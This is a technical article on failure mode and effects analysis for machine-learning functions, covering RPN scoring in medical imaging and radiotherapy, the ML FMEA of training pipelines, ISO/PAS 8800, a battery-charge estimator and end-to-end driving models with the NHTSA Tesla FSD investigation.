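EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's September 2026 article *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period had closed in March and the agency had not yet responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026, it also extended its concept paper on AI to "advanced automation",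 where the human user may be absent. Ratings like those in the last two columns of Daedalean's table would then apply.

The more technical guidance is to come from ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983. EUROCAE and SAE have been developing it together since 2019 and hope that authorities will accept it as a way for manufacturers to show compliance. A draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and EASA referred to it in its proposal. EUROCAE says in its annual report that the draft received extensive comments and that the working group aimed to publish the standard in the third quarter of 2026.

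Pai contributed parts of the runway-sign method to the groups writing ED-324. When Pai's paper appeared, EASA's guidance already proposed linking a network's performance to the safety budget but did not explain how to derive one from the other.

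## Scoring failure modes in medical image analysis

Aviation engineers start from a probability that a failure must not exceed. Hospital teams rarely have reliable failure data, so they give each failure in a clinical process the usual ratings for occurrence (O), severity (S) and detection (D). They then multiply the ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = O × S × D

A high detection rating means that staff are likely to overlook the failure. The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and teams usually deal with the failures with the highest RPNs first. The car industry dropped the RPN in the 2019 handbook, but hospitals still use it, including for learned functions that find tumours or outline organs in scans.

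### Why the car industry stopped multiplying

In slides introducing the handbook, AIAG and VDA (2019) objected that the RPN gives all three ratings equal weight and can't distinguish combinations with the same product. Their example was an RPN of 80, which 21 combinations produce. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 4 and detection 2 scores 80, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 4 and detection 10. The first could kill someone, while the second is a nuisance that goes undetected.

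A more basic objection is that the ratings are ranks, as are the severity levels that classification FMEA subtracts. Multiplying them treats an 8 as twice a 4. On the occurrence scale used in radiotherapy, 1 means a failure in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases and 10 means a failure in more than 5 per cent. If each step multiplies the frequency by roughly the same factor, that factor is about two. But going from 2 to 3 raises the RPN by 50 per cent, while going from 9 to 10 raises it by only 11 per cent. The RPN can also take only 120 different values, with none between 900 and 1,000.

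The action priority tables that replaced the RPN cover all 1,000 combinations of scores and give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, a high priority means the team must find a suitable action or improve its controls, and a medium priority means it should. For a low priority, further action is optional.

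The tables avoid the arithmetic but still depend on the same three judgements. Changing a rating by one step may have no effect or may move a row from medium to high. Giving severity the most weight doesn't help a team rank rows that all have the same severity, as with missed pedestrians.

### Scores for a lesion detector

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, worked through an example at the university hospital in Bern. A patient has a PET/CT scan, which combines X-ray images with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. A learned model marks possible tumours, then physicians interpret the result and decide on the treatment, so the model never acts on the patient directly.

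The method comes from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which published it for radiotherapy in 2016. A team using it maps the process, does an FMEA of each step, builds a fault tree and then decides where to put its checks. The table shows part of the FMEA.

| Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty data transfer | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
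| Faulty data transfer | Files of an unsuitable type | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Faulty model prediction | Breakdown of the hardware | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty model prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Faulty interpretation by physicians | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty interpretation by physicians | Faulty model output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

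Hardware failures are rare and obvious, though they can delay treatment. Input that the model wasn't built for should produce output that looks wrong. Small changes in the image can cause a non-robust model to make errors. Its output may omit a tumour but otherwise look normal, so Mercolli and colleagues gave non-robustness the worst detection rating.

The handbook would list a hardware failure that stops the model under "no function", separately from a wrong result. Here both are listed as a "faulty model prediction", and the difference appears mainly in the detection column. The RPN of 240 is 48 times the RPN of 5, with detection contributing a factor of 10, occurrence 3 and severity 1.6. The row for the non-robust model still combines missed tumours with falsely reported ones. Of these two errors, only a false report gives a later check something to examine, as with pedestrians.

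The detection rating is 10 partly because the method requires the team to ignore existing checks, including the physicians' review, in the first round. In the fault tree, a wrong prescription requires both a wrong output and a physician who doesn't notice it, so the team can lower the detection rating in the second round. If it dropped to 2, the RPN would fall from 240 to 48, although the model would make the same errors.

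Small disagreements over ratings also have large effects on the score. An occurrence rating of 2 instead of 3 would lower the non-robust model's score from 240 to 160. If two teams each differed from the published ratings by at most one step per column, one could arrive at 126 (2 × 7 × 9) and the other at 360 (4 × 9 × 10). Mercolli and colleagues warn that their scores are not a reference for real analyses, call the RPN uncertain and question whether multiplying the ratings is meaningful.

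The paper's table gives a faulty model output an occurrence rating of 6 as a cause of misinterpretation, but rates the causes of a faulty prediction only 1 to 3. On a scale that doubles at each step, a cause rated 6 occurs eight times as often as one rated 3.

The occurrence score of 3 is hard to justify from a model's test results. Mercolli and colleagues trained a network to outline livers on CT scans from 131 patients, and its outlines overlapped well with the correct ones. They then changed each pixel's value very slightly in the direction that increased the network's error. The image looked almost unchanged, but the outline was clearly worse. They chose a low occurrence score because they expected neither deliberate attacks nor unusual images. On the doubling scale, a 3 means a failure in roughly one patient in 2,000 to 5,000, which would be very good for a lesion detector.

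### The top rating starts at 5 per cent

A model that is wrong in 6 per cent of cases gets the same occurrence rating, 10, as one that is wrong in half of them, so developers could reduce errors from 50 to 6 per cent without changing the RPN. The scale suits rare mistakes, such as treating the wrong patient, but many learned functions fail often enough to score near the top. The scales in older car industry manuals covered a wider range of failure rates before reaching 10, which according to Quality Digest began at a failure probability of 50 per cent.

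The 6 per cent is realistic. In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) recorded every reported irregularity during the first year of a new treatment machine at the university hospital in Würzburg. Before each session, the machine's software proposes updated outlines of the tumour region and nearby organs. In 400 sessions, staff reported 24 cases (6 per cent) in which the proposed outline of the tumour region was so poor that moving the old one across gave a better result. Staff may not have reported every case.

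Models with the same occurrence rating can also differ greatly in the harm they cause. Suppose two models are each wrong in 60 of 1,000 patients. The first makes gross errors, such as outlining the wrong organ, and reviewers overlook 1 in 100 of them. The second draws the tumour's edge a few millimetres too tight, and reviewers overlook 40 in 100 of these errors. The first model's errors reach 0.6 patients and the second's reach 24. Both models get a 10 for occurrence, and the detection rating can raise the second model's RPN by at most a factor of 10, although its errors reach 40 times as many patients.

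Teams also need to agree on what a detection score of 10 means. In the 2022 paper, it means that a failure has a probability above 0.2 of going undetected. In the journal version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024), it means that failures are detected in at most 20 per cent of cases. If reviewers overlook 40 per cent of errors, the detection score would be 10 under the first definition but not under the second.

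### Automatic contouring in radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, clinicians outline the tumour and the organs to be spared on a scan (contouring), then plan the radiation beams. Learned functions now do much of the contouring and some of the planning. Several hospitals have published FMEAs of these systems.

In *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (2021), Nealon, Balter and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that automates contouring and treatment planning. They published the full study a year later as *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk*. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had four language models suggest failure modes of the same tool that the experts might have missed. In *Multicentre prospective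 risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (2025), De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues asked eight European centres to score the same hypothetical process, in which nobody checks anything until a physician and a physicist review the finished plan.

| Study | Who scored | Failure modes | Highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nealon and colleagues | Physicists, therapists, planners, physicians, developers and quality staff | 290, of which 126 arose only with automation; highest RPN 486 | Inadequate plan review, reliance on the system's report, skipped checks |
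| Wegener and colleagues | Eight people from three professions | 111; highest RPN 102.4 | A stand-in physician doesn't know the patient's details |
| De Kerf and colleagues | Eight teams, each with at least one radiation oncologist, one therapist and two physicists | A shared list, to which centres could add | Inadequate review of the plan and the automatic contours |
| Nair and colleagues | Physicists, developers and quality engineers | 79 new ones; highest RPN 360 | Users skip quality checks because they think the tool has done them |

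In the table, the main risks seem to come from how staff use the model. Nealon and colleagues attribute their ten highest-ranked failure modes to operator errors, software errors and automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. De Kerf and colleagues likewise conclude that the centres worry more about the points where people interact with the automation than about the automation itself.

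Their scores support this conclusion only in part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the centres gave manual review an average risk of 0.46 and automatic contouring 0.44, a difference much smaller than the variation between centres. When De Kerf and colleagues grouped the scores by cause, the highest risk came from models that don't generalise to unusual patients. The software that passes data from step to step scored only 0.07, so the centres evidently trusted the conventional software but not the learned functions.

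A wrong contour drawn by the model harms a patient only if the reviewer accepts it. A team can record this accident in the FMEA row for contouring, the row for review, or both, and the choice affects which action it considers. Nealon and colleagues removed unnecessary input from the user interface and improved the training in reviewing plans, but neither change makes the contours more accurate. When they rescored the failure modes afterward, the highest RPN fell from 486 to 288. This drop measures a change in their judgement. To show that patients were safer, they would have had to count errors before and after the changes.

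The ratings in Nair and colleagues' study also depend on each other. The highest-ranked problem with the model itself is that it contours patients from some ethnic groups less well. The experts gave this failure mode severity 5, occurrence 7 and detection 3, for an RPN of 105. The low detection rating makes sense if someone checks the contours. But in the three failure modes ranked above this one, users skip the checks, everyone assumes a colleague is responsible, or nobody is assigned to check the contours. Without a check, detection should be 10 and the RPN 350, almost as high as that of the top-ranked failure mode.

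Reviewers may miss a model's errors. De Kerf and colleagues argue that large errors are easy to notice and small ones do little harm, which leaves "mid-level" errors as the concern. Several centres also worried that staff who rarely draw contours will lose the skill to judge them. Errors that look plausible are therefore hard to detect at first, and may become harder to detect as staff rely on the model.

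*Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation* reports that automating the steps around contouring lowered the risk of eight failure modes, two of which had an RPN above 125. These reductions come from removing manual steps, so they don't show that the contours are correct.

### How far scorers agree

Few of these studies measured agreement between scorers, because most teams settled on one score together. Nealon and colleagues discussed and scored every failure mode in twenty 90-minute meetings. In *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy*, a team of eleven decided by majority. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, which doesn't concern AI, two physicists scored separately and then reached a consensus without recording how much their scores had differed.

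De Kerf and colleagues offer the best evidence of how scores vary between teams, since eight teams scored the same process. The scores differed so much that they divided each centre's ratings by that centre's highest rating before comparing them. Large differences remained, and the adjusted ratings for automatic planning had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in equipment and experience, which the study wasn't designed to separate from differences in judgement.

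Experience also changed the scores in Würzburg. Of the 20 highest-ranked failure modes after the first year, 11 had ranked lower than 20th before it and two were new. Experience explains only part of the difference, because the team had also changed its rating scale and some of its procedures. Incorrect target outlines from the software moved up only to 19th place, with an RPN of 43.2, which seems low for an error that staff had reported in 6 per cent of sessions. The score is probably low because a physician reviews every outline before treatment, so staff usually catch the error.

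Nair and colleagues compared their experts' scores for 79 failure modes with the language models' scores. The average RPN was 110 for the language models and 36 for the experts. Both gave similar occurrence scores, but the language models gave higher scores for severity (7.3 against 4.1) and difficulty of detection (5.4 against 2.8). The study can't show which scores are more accurate, because nobody knows how often these failures happen or how often staff catch them.

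RPNs from different hospitals are even harder to compare. Nealon and colleagues acted on scores above 125, while the surface-guided study used a threshold of 100, partly to keep the number of failure modes manageable. In *Operating procedures, risk management and challenges during implementation*, a clinic that uses magnetic resonance images to guide treatment gave its two most serious risks an RPN of 42. One of them was an error in the automatic contour of the skin, which can distort the calculated dose. At MD Anderson, the average RPN was 56.3 before the changes.

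## Analysing the training process instead of the function

The hospital teams did process FMEAs, in which they listed the steps of a treatment and asked how each could go wrong. Process FMEA comes from manufacturing. Engineers use a design FMEA of a brake to find how a seal might leak, and a process FMEA to find how the machine that fits the seal might leave it crooked. The items in a process FMEA are the steps of the process, and each step should add something to the product.

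Analysing the training process is attractive for learned functions because a network has no parts to inspect, but its developers can describe every step they took to make it. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, treat the trained model as the product and the training pipeline as the factory. They note that ISO/TR 5469, a 2024 ISO report on AI and functional safety, mentions FMEA "at the process level" but gives little guidance on how to do it.

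### Eleven steps

For each step, the ML FMEA lists the ways it can fail, their causes and known remedies. The table gives one shortened example for each step.

| Step | What it should add | How it can fail | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | A definition of the problem and the data it needs | The request leaves out important conditions | Ask experts in the field |
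| 2. Collect data | Raw data with enough variety | Collection takes so long that the season changes | Set limits on place, season and time of day |
| 3. Ingest data | All the data in one store | Sensor messages get lost | Resend them; compare with other sensors |
| 4. Validate data | Assurance that the data are accurate and complete | A dirty lens distorts the images | Compare readings with earlier recordings |
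| 5. Preprocess data | Data in a form suitable for training | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the preparation of features |
| 6. Train model | A model fitted to the data | The model fits the training data too closely | Cross-validation |
| 7. Tune model | Better settings | The tuned model does worse on new data | Use a separate validation set |
| 8. Analyse model | An understanding of its errors | Developers rely on a single metric | Use several metrics; study the errors |
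| 9. Deploy model | A model that runs on the product's computer | The computer has too little memory | Check automatically before release |
| 10. Validate model | Evidence from unseen data | The test set doesn't represent real use | Test in the real world |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Early signs of declining performance | Nobody notices the decline | Monitor the data and the errors |

Schmitt and colleagues also published a template with the failure modes, causes and remedies already filled in. A team adds its own ratings and multiplies them to get an RPN, as hospitals do.

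Some of the remedies don't match the failures. For delays in ingesting data, the paper suggests data quality checks, which don't speed up ingestion. For a badly chosen algorithm, it suggests optimising the settings, which leaves the team with the same algorithm. Schmitt gave better advice when he presented the method at Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* in 2025, suggesting that teams train several types of model on the same data and compare them.

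Different guide words can also lead to the same failure mode. For preprocessing, "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" all lead to "insufficient data preprocessing", and only the causes differ.

### A data collection that misses the night

Suppose a team developing a pedestrian detector asks for 100,000 images, 30 per cent of them taken at night, and receives only 3,000 night images. The entries below are invented but follow the template.

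| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | 3 per cent of the images show night scenes instead of 30 |
| Cause | The recording crews work from 8 am to 5 pm |
| Effect on the model | It misses more pedestrians at night |
| Effect on the vehicle | The car brakes late or not at all; possible fatal collision |
| Existing control | An automatic check of file formats |
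| Ratings | Severity 10, occurrence 5, detection 7; RPN 350 |
| Action | Add evening shifts; count images by lighting before training |
| Ratings after the action | Severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 2; RPN 40 |

This cause is as specific as dirt in brake fluid, and someone can address it by changing the shifts. The functional FMEA of the same detector would probably have listed "poor generalisation", which does not identify what to change.

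Later steps could easily miss the gap. The format check in step 4 accepts the images because every file is valid. Cross-validation in step 6 repeatedly holds out one part of the data and trains on the rest, but every part has the same shortage of night images. If the test images in step 10 come from the same recordings, the result will look good as well. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians by day and 30 per cent at night, and the team accepts an overall miss rate of up to 10 per cent. With 3 per cent night images, and pedestrians spread evenly over the images, the measured rate is 0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × 30 = 5.75 per cent, and the detector passes. With the 30 per cent that the team requested, the rate would be 12.5 per cent, and the detector would fail.

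The row is a hypothesis about what causes the misses until the team has added the images and retrained the model. If weak headlights cause them, as they may for the production cars in Hsu's tests, evening shifts won't help.

### Evidence from a truck developer

Schmitt and colleagues report no results in the 2025 paper. They write that future work must demonstrate a proof of concept, and most of the benefits they claim concern documentation and communication. For example, the table can serve as a checklist or as evidence in a safety case. The benefit Schmitt values most is that the table gives machine learning engineers and safety assessors a common language. That is plausible, but a common language would not by itself make a detector miss fewer people.

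Five of the six authors worked for Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous trucks. The sixth, Bodo Seifert, works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland and left Torc about a year before the online event. Their experience is relevant, but they also stand to benefit from a method that could support a safety case for their products.

Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) report applying the method to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot in *The ML FMEA in Action*. They call it "proven" in the abstract but do not compare error rates with and without it there. They added a step for constructing ground truth, which the original eleven steps lacked even though a supervised detector learns from images that people have marked. They also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the usual ones were ambiguous for machine learning.

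Their other new step, "Step Zero", comes first and consists of defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system. The ML FMEA therefore now begins by analysing what the function must do and what happens if it fails.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 continues to apply to the rest of the vehicle function, including conventional software that prepares the model's input.

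The developers allocate safety requirements to the AI system. The safety analysis then has to give confidence that AI errors are sufficiently unlikely to violate those requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) summarises the aims of this analysis as finding safety-related faults and errors, analysing their causes, and developing measures against them. The measures can change the model, the data, the development process or the requirements themselves. The paper lists FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees among the suitable methods.

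ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate lifecycle for data, which runs from requirements through design, collection and testing to maintenance and includes a safety analysis of the dataset. Each safety requirement needs a link, traceable in both directions, to the dataset requirements that support it. For example, a requirement that the detector miss at most 5 per cent of pedestrians at night might be linked to a dataset requirement for 30,000 night images. The team can then look up which safety requirement is at risk if only 3,000 images are collected, and which data to examine first if the detector fails the night requirement in testing.

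ISO/PAS 8800 also requires monitoring after release and a new approval for any modified AI system. Because the analysis also has to start from requirements on the function, a developer who does only an ML FMEA would cover only part of what the specification requires.

### An estimator of battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues applied this approach to a simpler function than pedestrian detection, estimating the state of charge of an electric car's battery. The state of charge is the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity, and the car can't measure it directly. Conventional methods add up the current flowing in and out or infer the charge from the voltage. The learned estimator is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence of measurements. It takes 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature and outputs one estimate of the state of charge.

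This is a regression function, which outputs a number on a continuous scale. It always produces a number while the software runs, so the typical failure is a wrong value. The direction of the error matters, as it does for speed limits. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. Skoglund and colleagues treat this as the most severe hazard.

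Skoglund and colleagues treat the estimator as a sensor and take its failure modes from ISO 26262: a signal outside the valid range, a constant offset, a signal stuck at a valid value, and oscillation. This list divides "wrong value" by how the error behaves over time, and includes the stuck output that Molloy and McDermid's guide words lack. The network adds two concerns, whether the training data were good enough and whether they still apply years later. Skoglund and colleagues don't count these as new failure modes, because poor data would show up as one of the four kinds of wrong value.

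To limit the consequences, they propose a "safety cage", a simple conventional program that monitors the voltage and temperature and blocks the network's estimate if it could lead to overheating. The network itself would then need no safety requirements, but only if the cage can intervene in all the network's failure modes.

Skoglund and colleagues tested how the network, which other researchers had trained, reacts to faulty inputs. The network receives each reading as a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1. In each case, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 cases. They then compared the network's estimates with those it gave for the original data.

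Most bits affect only distant decimal places and made little difference, but the bits that set a number's scale caused large errors. Holding the twelfth bit at 1 doubles any value between 0.5 and 1, so 0.8 becomes 1.6. Holding one of the third to tenth bits at 0 reduces 0.8 to 0.05 or less. A range check would catch 1.6 but not 0.05, because 0.05 is a permitted value.

The size of an input error was a poor predictor of its effect. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most, but temperature errors changed the estimates least and voltage errors changed them most. The effect also depended on the battery's charge. Fixing the eleventh bit of the voltage at 1 made the estimates wrong mainly below 44 per cent charge, because that fault only alters values below 0.5 and the voltage reading falls during discharge. An FMEA team could hardly have predicted the ranking of the inputs from the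 specification, so the experiment provides information for the effects column that a discussion among experts would not.

By FMEA convention, though, a stuck voltage reading is a failure of the preceding function, "measure voltage". The experiments therefore show how a conventional fault passes through a learned function, but don't test the two concerns specific to learning. They also measure the change in the estimate, so a network whose charge estimate was badly wrong from the start and stayed equally wrong would have scored perfectly.

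An ML FMEA would have pointed to a different weakness. The training data consisted of six discharge cycles and no charging, while the worst hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe that their results also illustrate charging, but they tested neither charging nor the safety cage. If a voltage sensor sticks, the cage would receive the same false reading as the network unless the cage has its own sensor.

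### Parts rated as not safety-relevant

Whether anyone does such an analysis depends on the function's rating. ISO 26262 combines ratings for severity (S), exposure to the situation (E) and controllability by the driver (C) into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. Combinations with too little risk for level A get the label QM (quality management) and need only normal good practice. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that developers wrongly take QM to mean that nothing dangerous can happen.

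Their example is a feature that steers on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A learned perception module has to confirm that the car is on a suitable road. On a similar road running beside a motorway, its output wrongly places the car on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, but one step more in any of the three values would give level A. ISO 21448 has no exposure rating at this point. It requires a closer look at the remaining risk whenever harm is possible and the driver may not be able to prevent it, so the hazard can't be dismissed under that standard. They also doubt the usual argument that the driver will intervene, because drivers may not know which roads the feature works on. If the car offers the feature, many drivers will probably believe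 that it works on that road.

The argument for analysing such parts is sound, but the example doesn't show how dangerous they are. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit and derive nine requirements for the module. One requirement is at least 99 per cent correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. Another is that the module computes its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, five a second makes 180,000 in ten hours. The 99 per cent limit would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, while the other limit allows only one.

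The stricter limit may not be enough either. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. Their example target for the whole system is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one error in 1,000 could be allowed to lead to one. None of the nine requirements mentions data from roads beside motorways, the situation that created the hazard. A team that linked hazards to dataset requirements, as ISO/PAS 8800 calls for, should notice the omission.

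### From a good process to a good function

At Torc's event, Schmitt summed up the idea behind the ML FMEA as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". This inference has support in a brake factory, because engineers know how far a seal may deviate before it leaks and inspectors can measure each seal against that tolerance. But no one knows how many missing night images a pedestrian detector can tolerate, and the number may differ between two training runs on the same data because training involves random choices.

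When someone asked how to judge whether the measures are rigorous enough, Seifert suggested starting from the system's permitted failure rate and calculating how many images in a set of 1,000 may have wrong labels. Pai could make a similar calculation for runway signs because a missed sign leads directly to a missing alert. There is no comparable formula linking a wrong label to a missed pedestrian. Seifert added that the FMEA itself won't determine the rigour, although Schmitt and colleagues had listed a technique that indicates the needed rigour among the things existing standards lacked.

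Occurrence ratings also mean something different for training than for manufacturing. A factory may press a million seals a year, so a defect rate of 3 in 10,000 describes how many cars will leak. A team trains one network and copies it into every car. Suppose that one data collection in ten includes too few night images, and that the detector then misses 30 per cent of pedestrians at night instead of 12. The average over all possible collections is 13.8 per cent, but every car in a given fleet has the same miss rate, either 12 or 30 per cent, and a night test would show which.

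Even a perfect pipeline doesn't answer the functional questions. The row about night scenes doesn't include how many frames the detector can miss before the car must brake, or whether a driver is there to compensate. The same shortage of images could slightly degrade a parking camera but make an automatic brake deadly. The process table can include this difference in severity only if another analysis supplies it. Seifert told the audience that, as an assessor, he wouldn't be happy with a team that did the process FMEA without a hazard analysis.

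*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) more broadly criticises researchers who apply FMEA and other safety techniques to models and datasets without regard to where in a system's life the techniques belong and what their output means. The ML FMEA avoids part of this problem because process FMEA was meant for production steps. However, a low RPN in the process table is not evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians.

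### Entries that two tables can share

In an ordinary car project, the FMEA tables overlap by design. Schmitt described how severity ratings pass down from the system FMEA and occurrence ratings pass up to it. For a learned function, severity ratings pass down as usual, but occurrence ratings can't pass up unchanged, because the probability that data collection went wrong isn't the probability that the detector misses someone. The function's occurrence rating should come from tests of the trained network, separately for each condition.

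The table shows how the entries for night scenes could fit together.

| Entry | Place in the process table | Place in the functional table | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few night images | Failure mode of "collect data" | Possible cause | Count of images by lighting |
| The detector misses a person at night | Effect | Failure mode ("no function") | Functional analysis |
| Severity 10 | Copied | Rated | Effect on the vehicle |
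| Miss rate at night | Check in "validate model" | Basis for the occurrence rating | Tests of the trained network |
| Night images added | Action | Action | Both teams |

The first entry should stay a "possible" cause in the functional table until retraining confirms it. At the event, Pennar, another author, pointed out that a safety team may respond to a failure by asking for more training data when the real problem is that annotators repeatedly marked the existing images wrongly. The process table lists both explanations, and the team can check a sample of the marks before it pays for evening shifts.

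Wrongly marked images may affect every row of the functional table, and a missed wheelchair user may have causes in five steps of the pipeline. If each row has a number, a team can at least search for rows with no match in the other table. If the functional row for wheelchair users has no matching data request, the team can see before any training that nobody has asked for those images. A data request with no matching functional row may waste money, or it may reveal a function that the team forgot to analyse. The search can't find a case that both tables leave out, as could happen with the firefighter in Gauerhof's example.

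## End-to-end driving models without separate functions

The functional table and the process table can share a row about missed pedestrians only if the car has a pedestrian detector, a part of the software that outputs a list of people. An end-to-end driving model may not have one. It is a single neural network that turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds, or directly into steering and braking. It may avoid pedestrians reliably without producing any output that an engineer could compare with the people in the scene.

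### Two designs

In the simplest design, the path or the controls are the only output. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version built at NVIDIA. The network steered a car using camera images. Its only training signal was the steering angle chosen by human drivers, with no labels for the edges of the road. Tesla moved its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), towards this design in 2024. The release notes for version 12 describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

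In the second design, the network also outputs intermediate results. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presents a well-known example, UniAD. Its stages track road users, map the lanes, predict how others will move, mark the areas they will occupy, and finally plan the path. A more recent model, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), outputs a short written explanation of its decision along with the path. The two designs overlap in practice. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that FSD's network can also output results that people can read, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space.

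For an FMEA, the position of these results in the network matters more than their number. Suppose the network computes internal values from the images, and one branch uses them to list pedestrians and another uses them to plan the path. Deleting the first branch after training would not change how the car drives. If the planner instead receives the list as an input, a pedestrian missing from the list can change the path. Only the second arrangement makes "detect pedestrians" a lower-level function whose failure can cause a failure of the car.

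### Functions of the whole car

An analyst who can't identify functions inside the network can still analyze functions of the car, such as stopping for a red light. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Lindland (2025) applies his seven failure modes to functions such as braking and links each one to the 36 types of pre-crash situation defined by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. For example, a car that fails to accelerate may not clear an area in time, so another vehicle hits it. The analysis doesn't require knowing how the software chose to brake or accelerate.

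The table applies four failure modes to three such functions.

| Function | Loss | Commission | Late | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a red light | Drives through the junction | Stops at a green light | Brakes so late that it stops beyond the line | Brakes much harder than necessary |
| Stay out of the opposing lanes | Drives towards oncoming traffic | Refuses to cross the centre line to pass a parked lorry | Returns to its lane too late after passing | Keeps so far from the centre that it hits the kerb |
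| Slow down in an active school zone | Keeps its normal speed | Slows down when the zone isn't active | Slows down only after entering the zone | Slows to walking pace |

The failure categories of a functional FMEA fit end-to-end driving models, but they describe the car's behaviour, not the network's output. An end-to-end network outputs a path for as long as it runs, so when the car drives through a red light, the network has output a wrong path rather than no path. The failure counts as a "loss" only because the analyst has defined stopping at red lights as a function.

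A team can define "late" in numbers, as it could for automatic braking. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² has to start slowing 100 metres before the stop line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 63 metres. If the car hasn't started to brake at 100 metres, the driver has about 1.8 seconds to notice and decide to take over. The failure mode "no braking by 63 metres before the stop line" would be precise, and engineers could test for it without examining the network's internals.

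The row below is for a car that stops at a red light and then moves off too soon. The entries are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Stop for a red light and stay stopped until it turns green |
| Failure mode | Early function: the car moves off while its light is still red |
| Effect | The car enters the junction and another car hits it from the side |
| Cause | The network planned a path through the junction |
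| Possible triggering condition | The light for the neighbouring lane turns green |
| Existing detection | Test drives and simulation |
| Severity | 10 |
| Action | Add recordings of such junctions, retrain and repeat all tests |

The cause only restates the failure. In a car with separate functions, the team could list several causes: the detector missed the light, reported the wrong colour or assigned the light to the wrong lane, or a planning rule let the car go. Each would have its own tests and remedy. As with the pedestrian detector, the triggering condition remains a guess until engineers stage it. An analysis of the training process could suggest other possible causes but couldn't show which of them produced this failure.

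### A real list of failures

NHTSA's description of the investigation it opened on 7 October 2025 resembles the first columns of such a table. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigation covers about 2.88 million Tesla vehicles and concerns FSD manoeuvres that break traffic law. NHTSA had by then counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The table lists the reports by type, and the numbers overlap because some complaints alleged more than one failure.

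| Alleged failure | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports | Possible failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't stop fully at a red light, doesn't stay stopped, or shows the driver the wrong signal | 18 | – | 1 | Partial, early or wrong value |
| Enters a junction against a red light and crashes | – | 6 | – | Loss or early |
| Enters opposing lanes, crosses a double yellow line or tries to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 | Loss of "stay out of the opposing lanes" |
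| Goes straight on from a turn-only lane or turns from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 | Wrong value |

The investigation covers every FSD version that Tesla labelled "Supervised" or "Beta", including older ones with much more hand-written code, so the reports are not limited to failures of end-to-end models. They do show that one list of vehicle-level functions can cover failures from both kinds of software without rewording.

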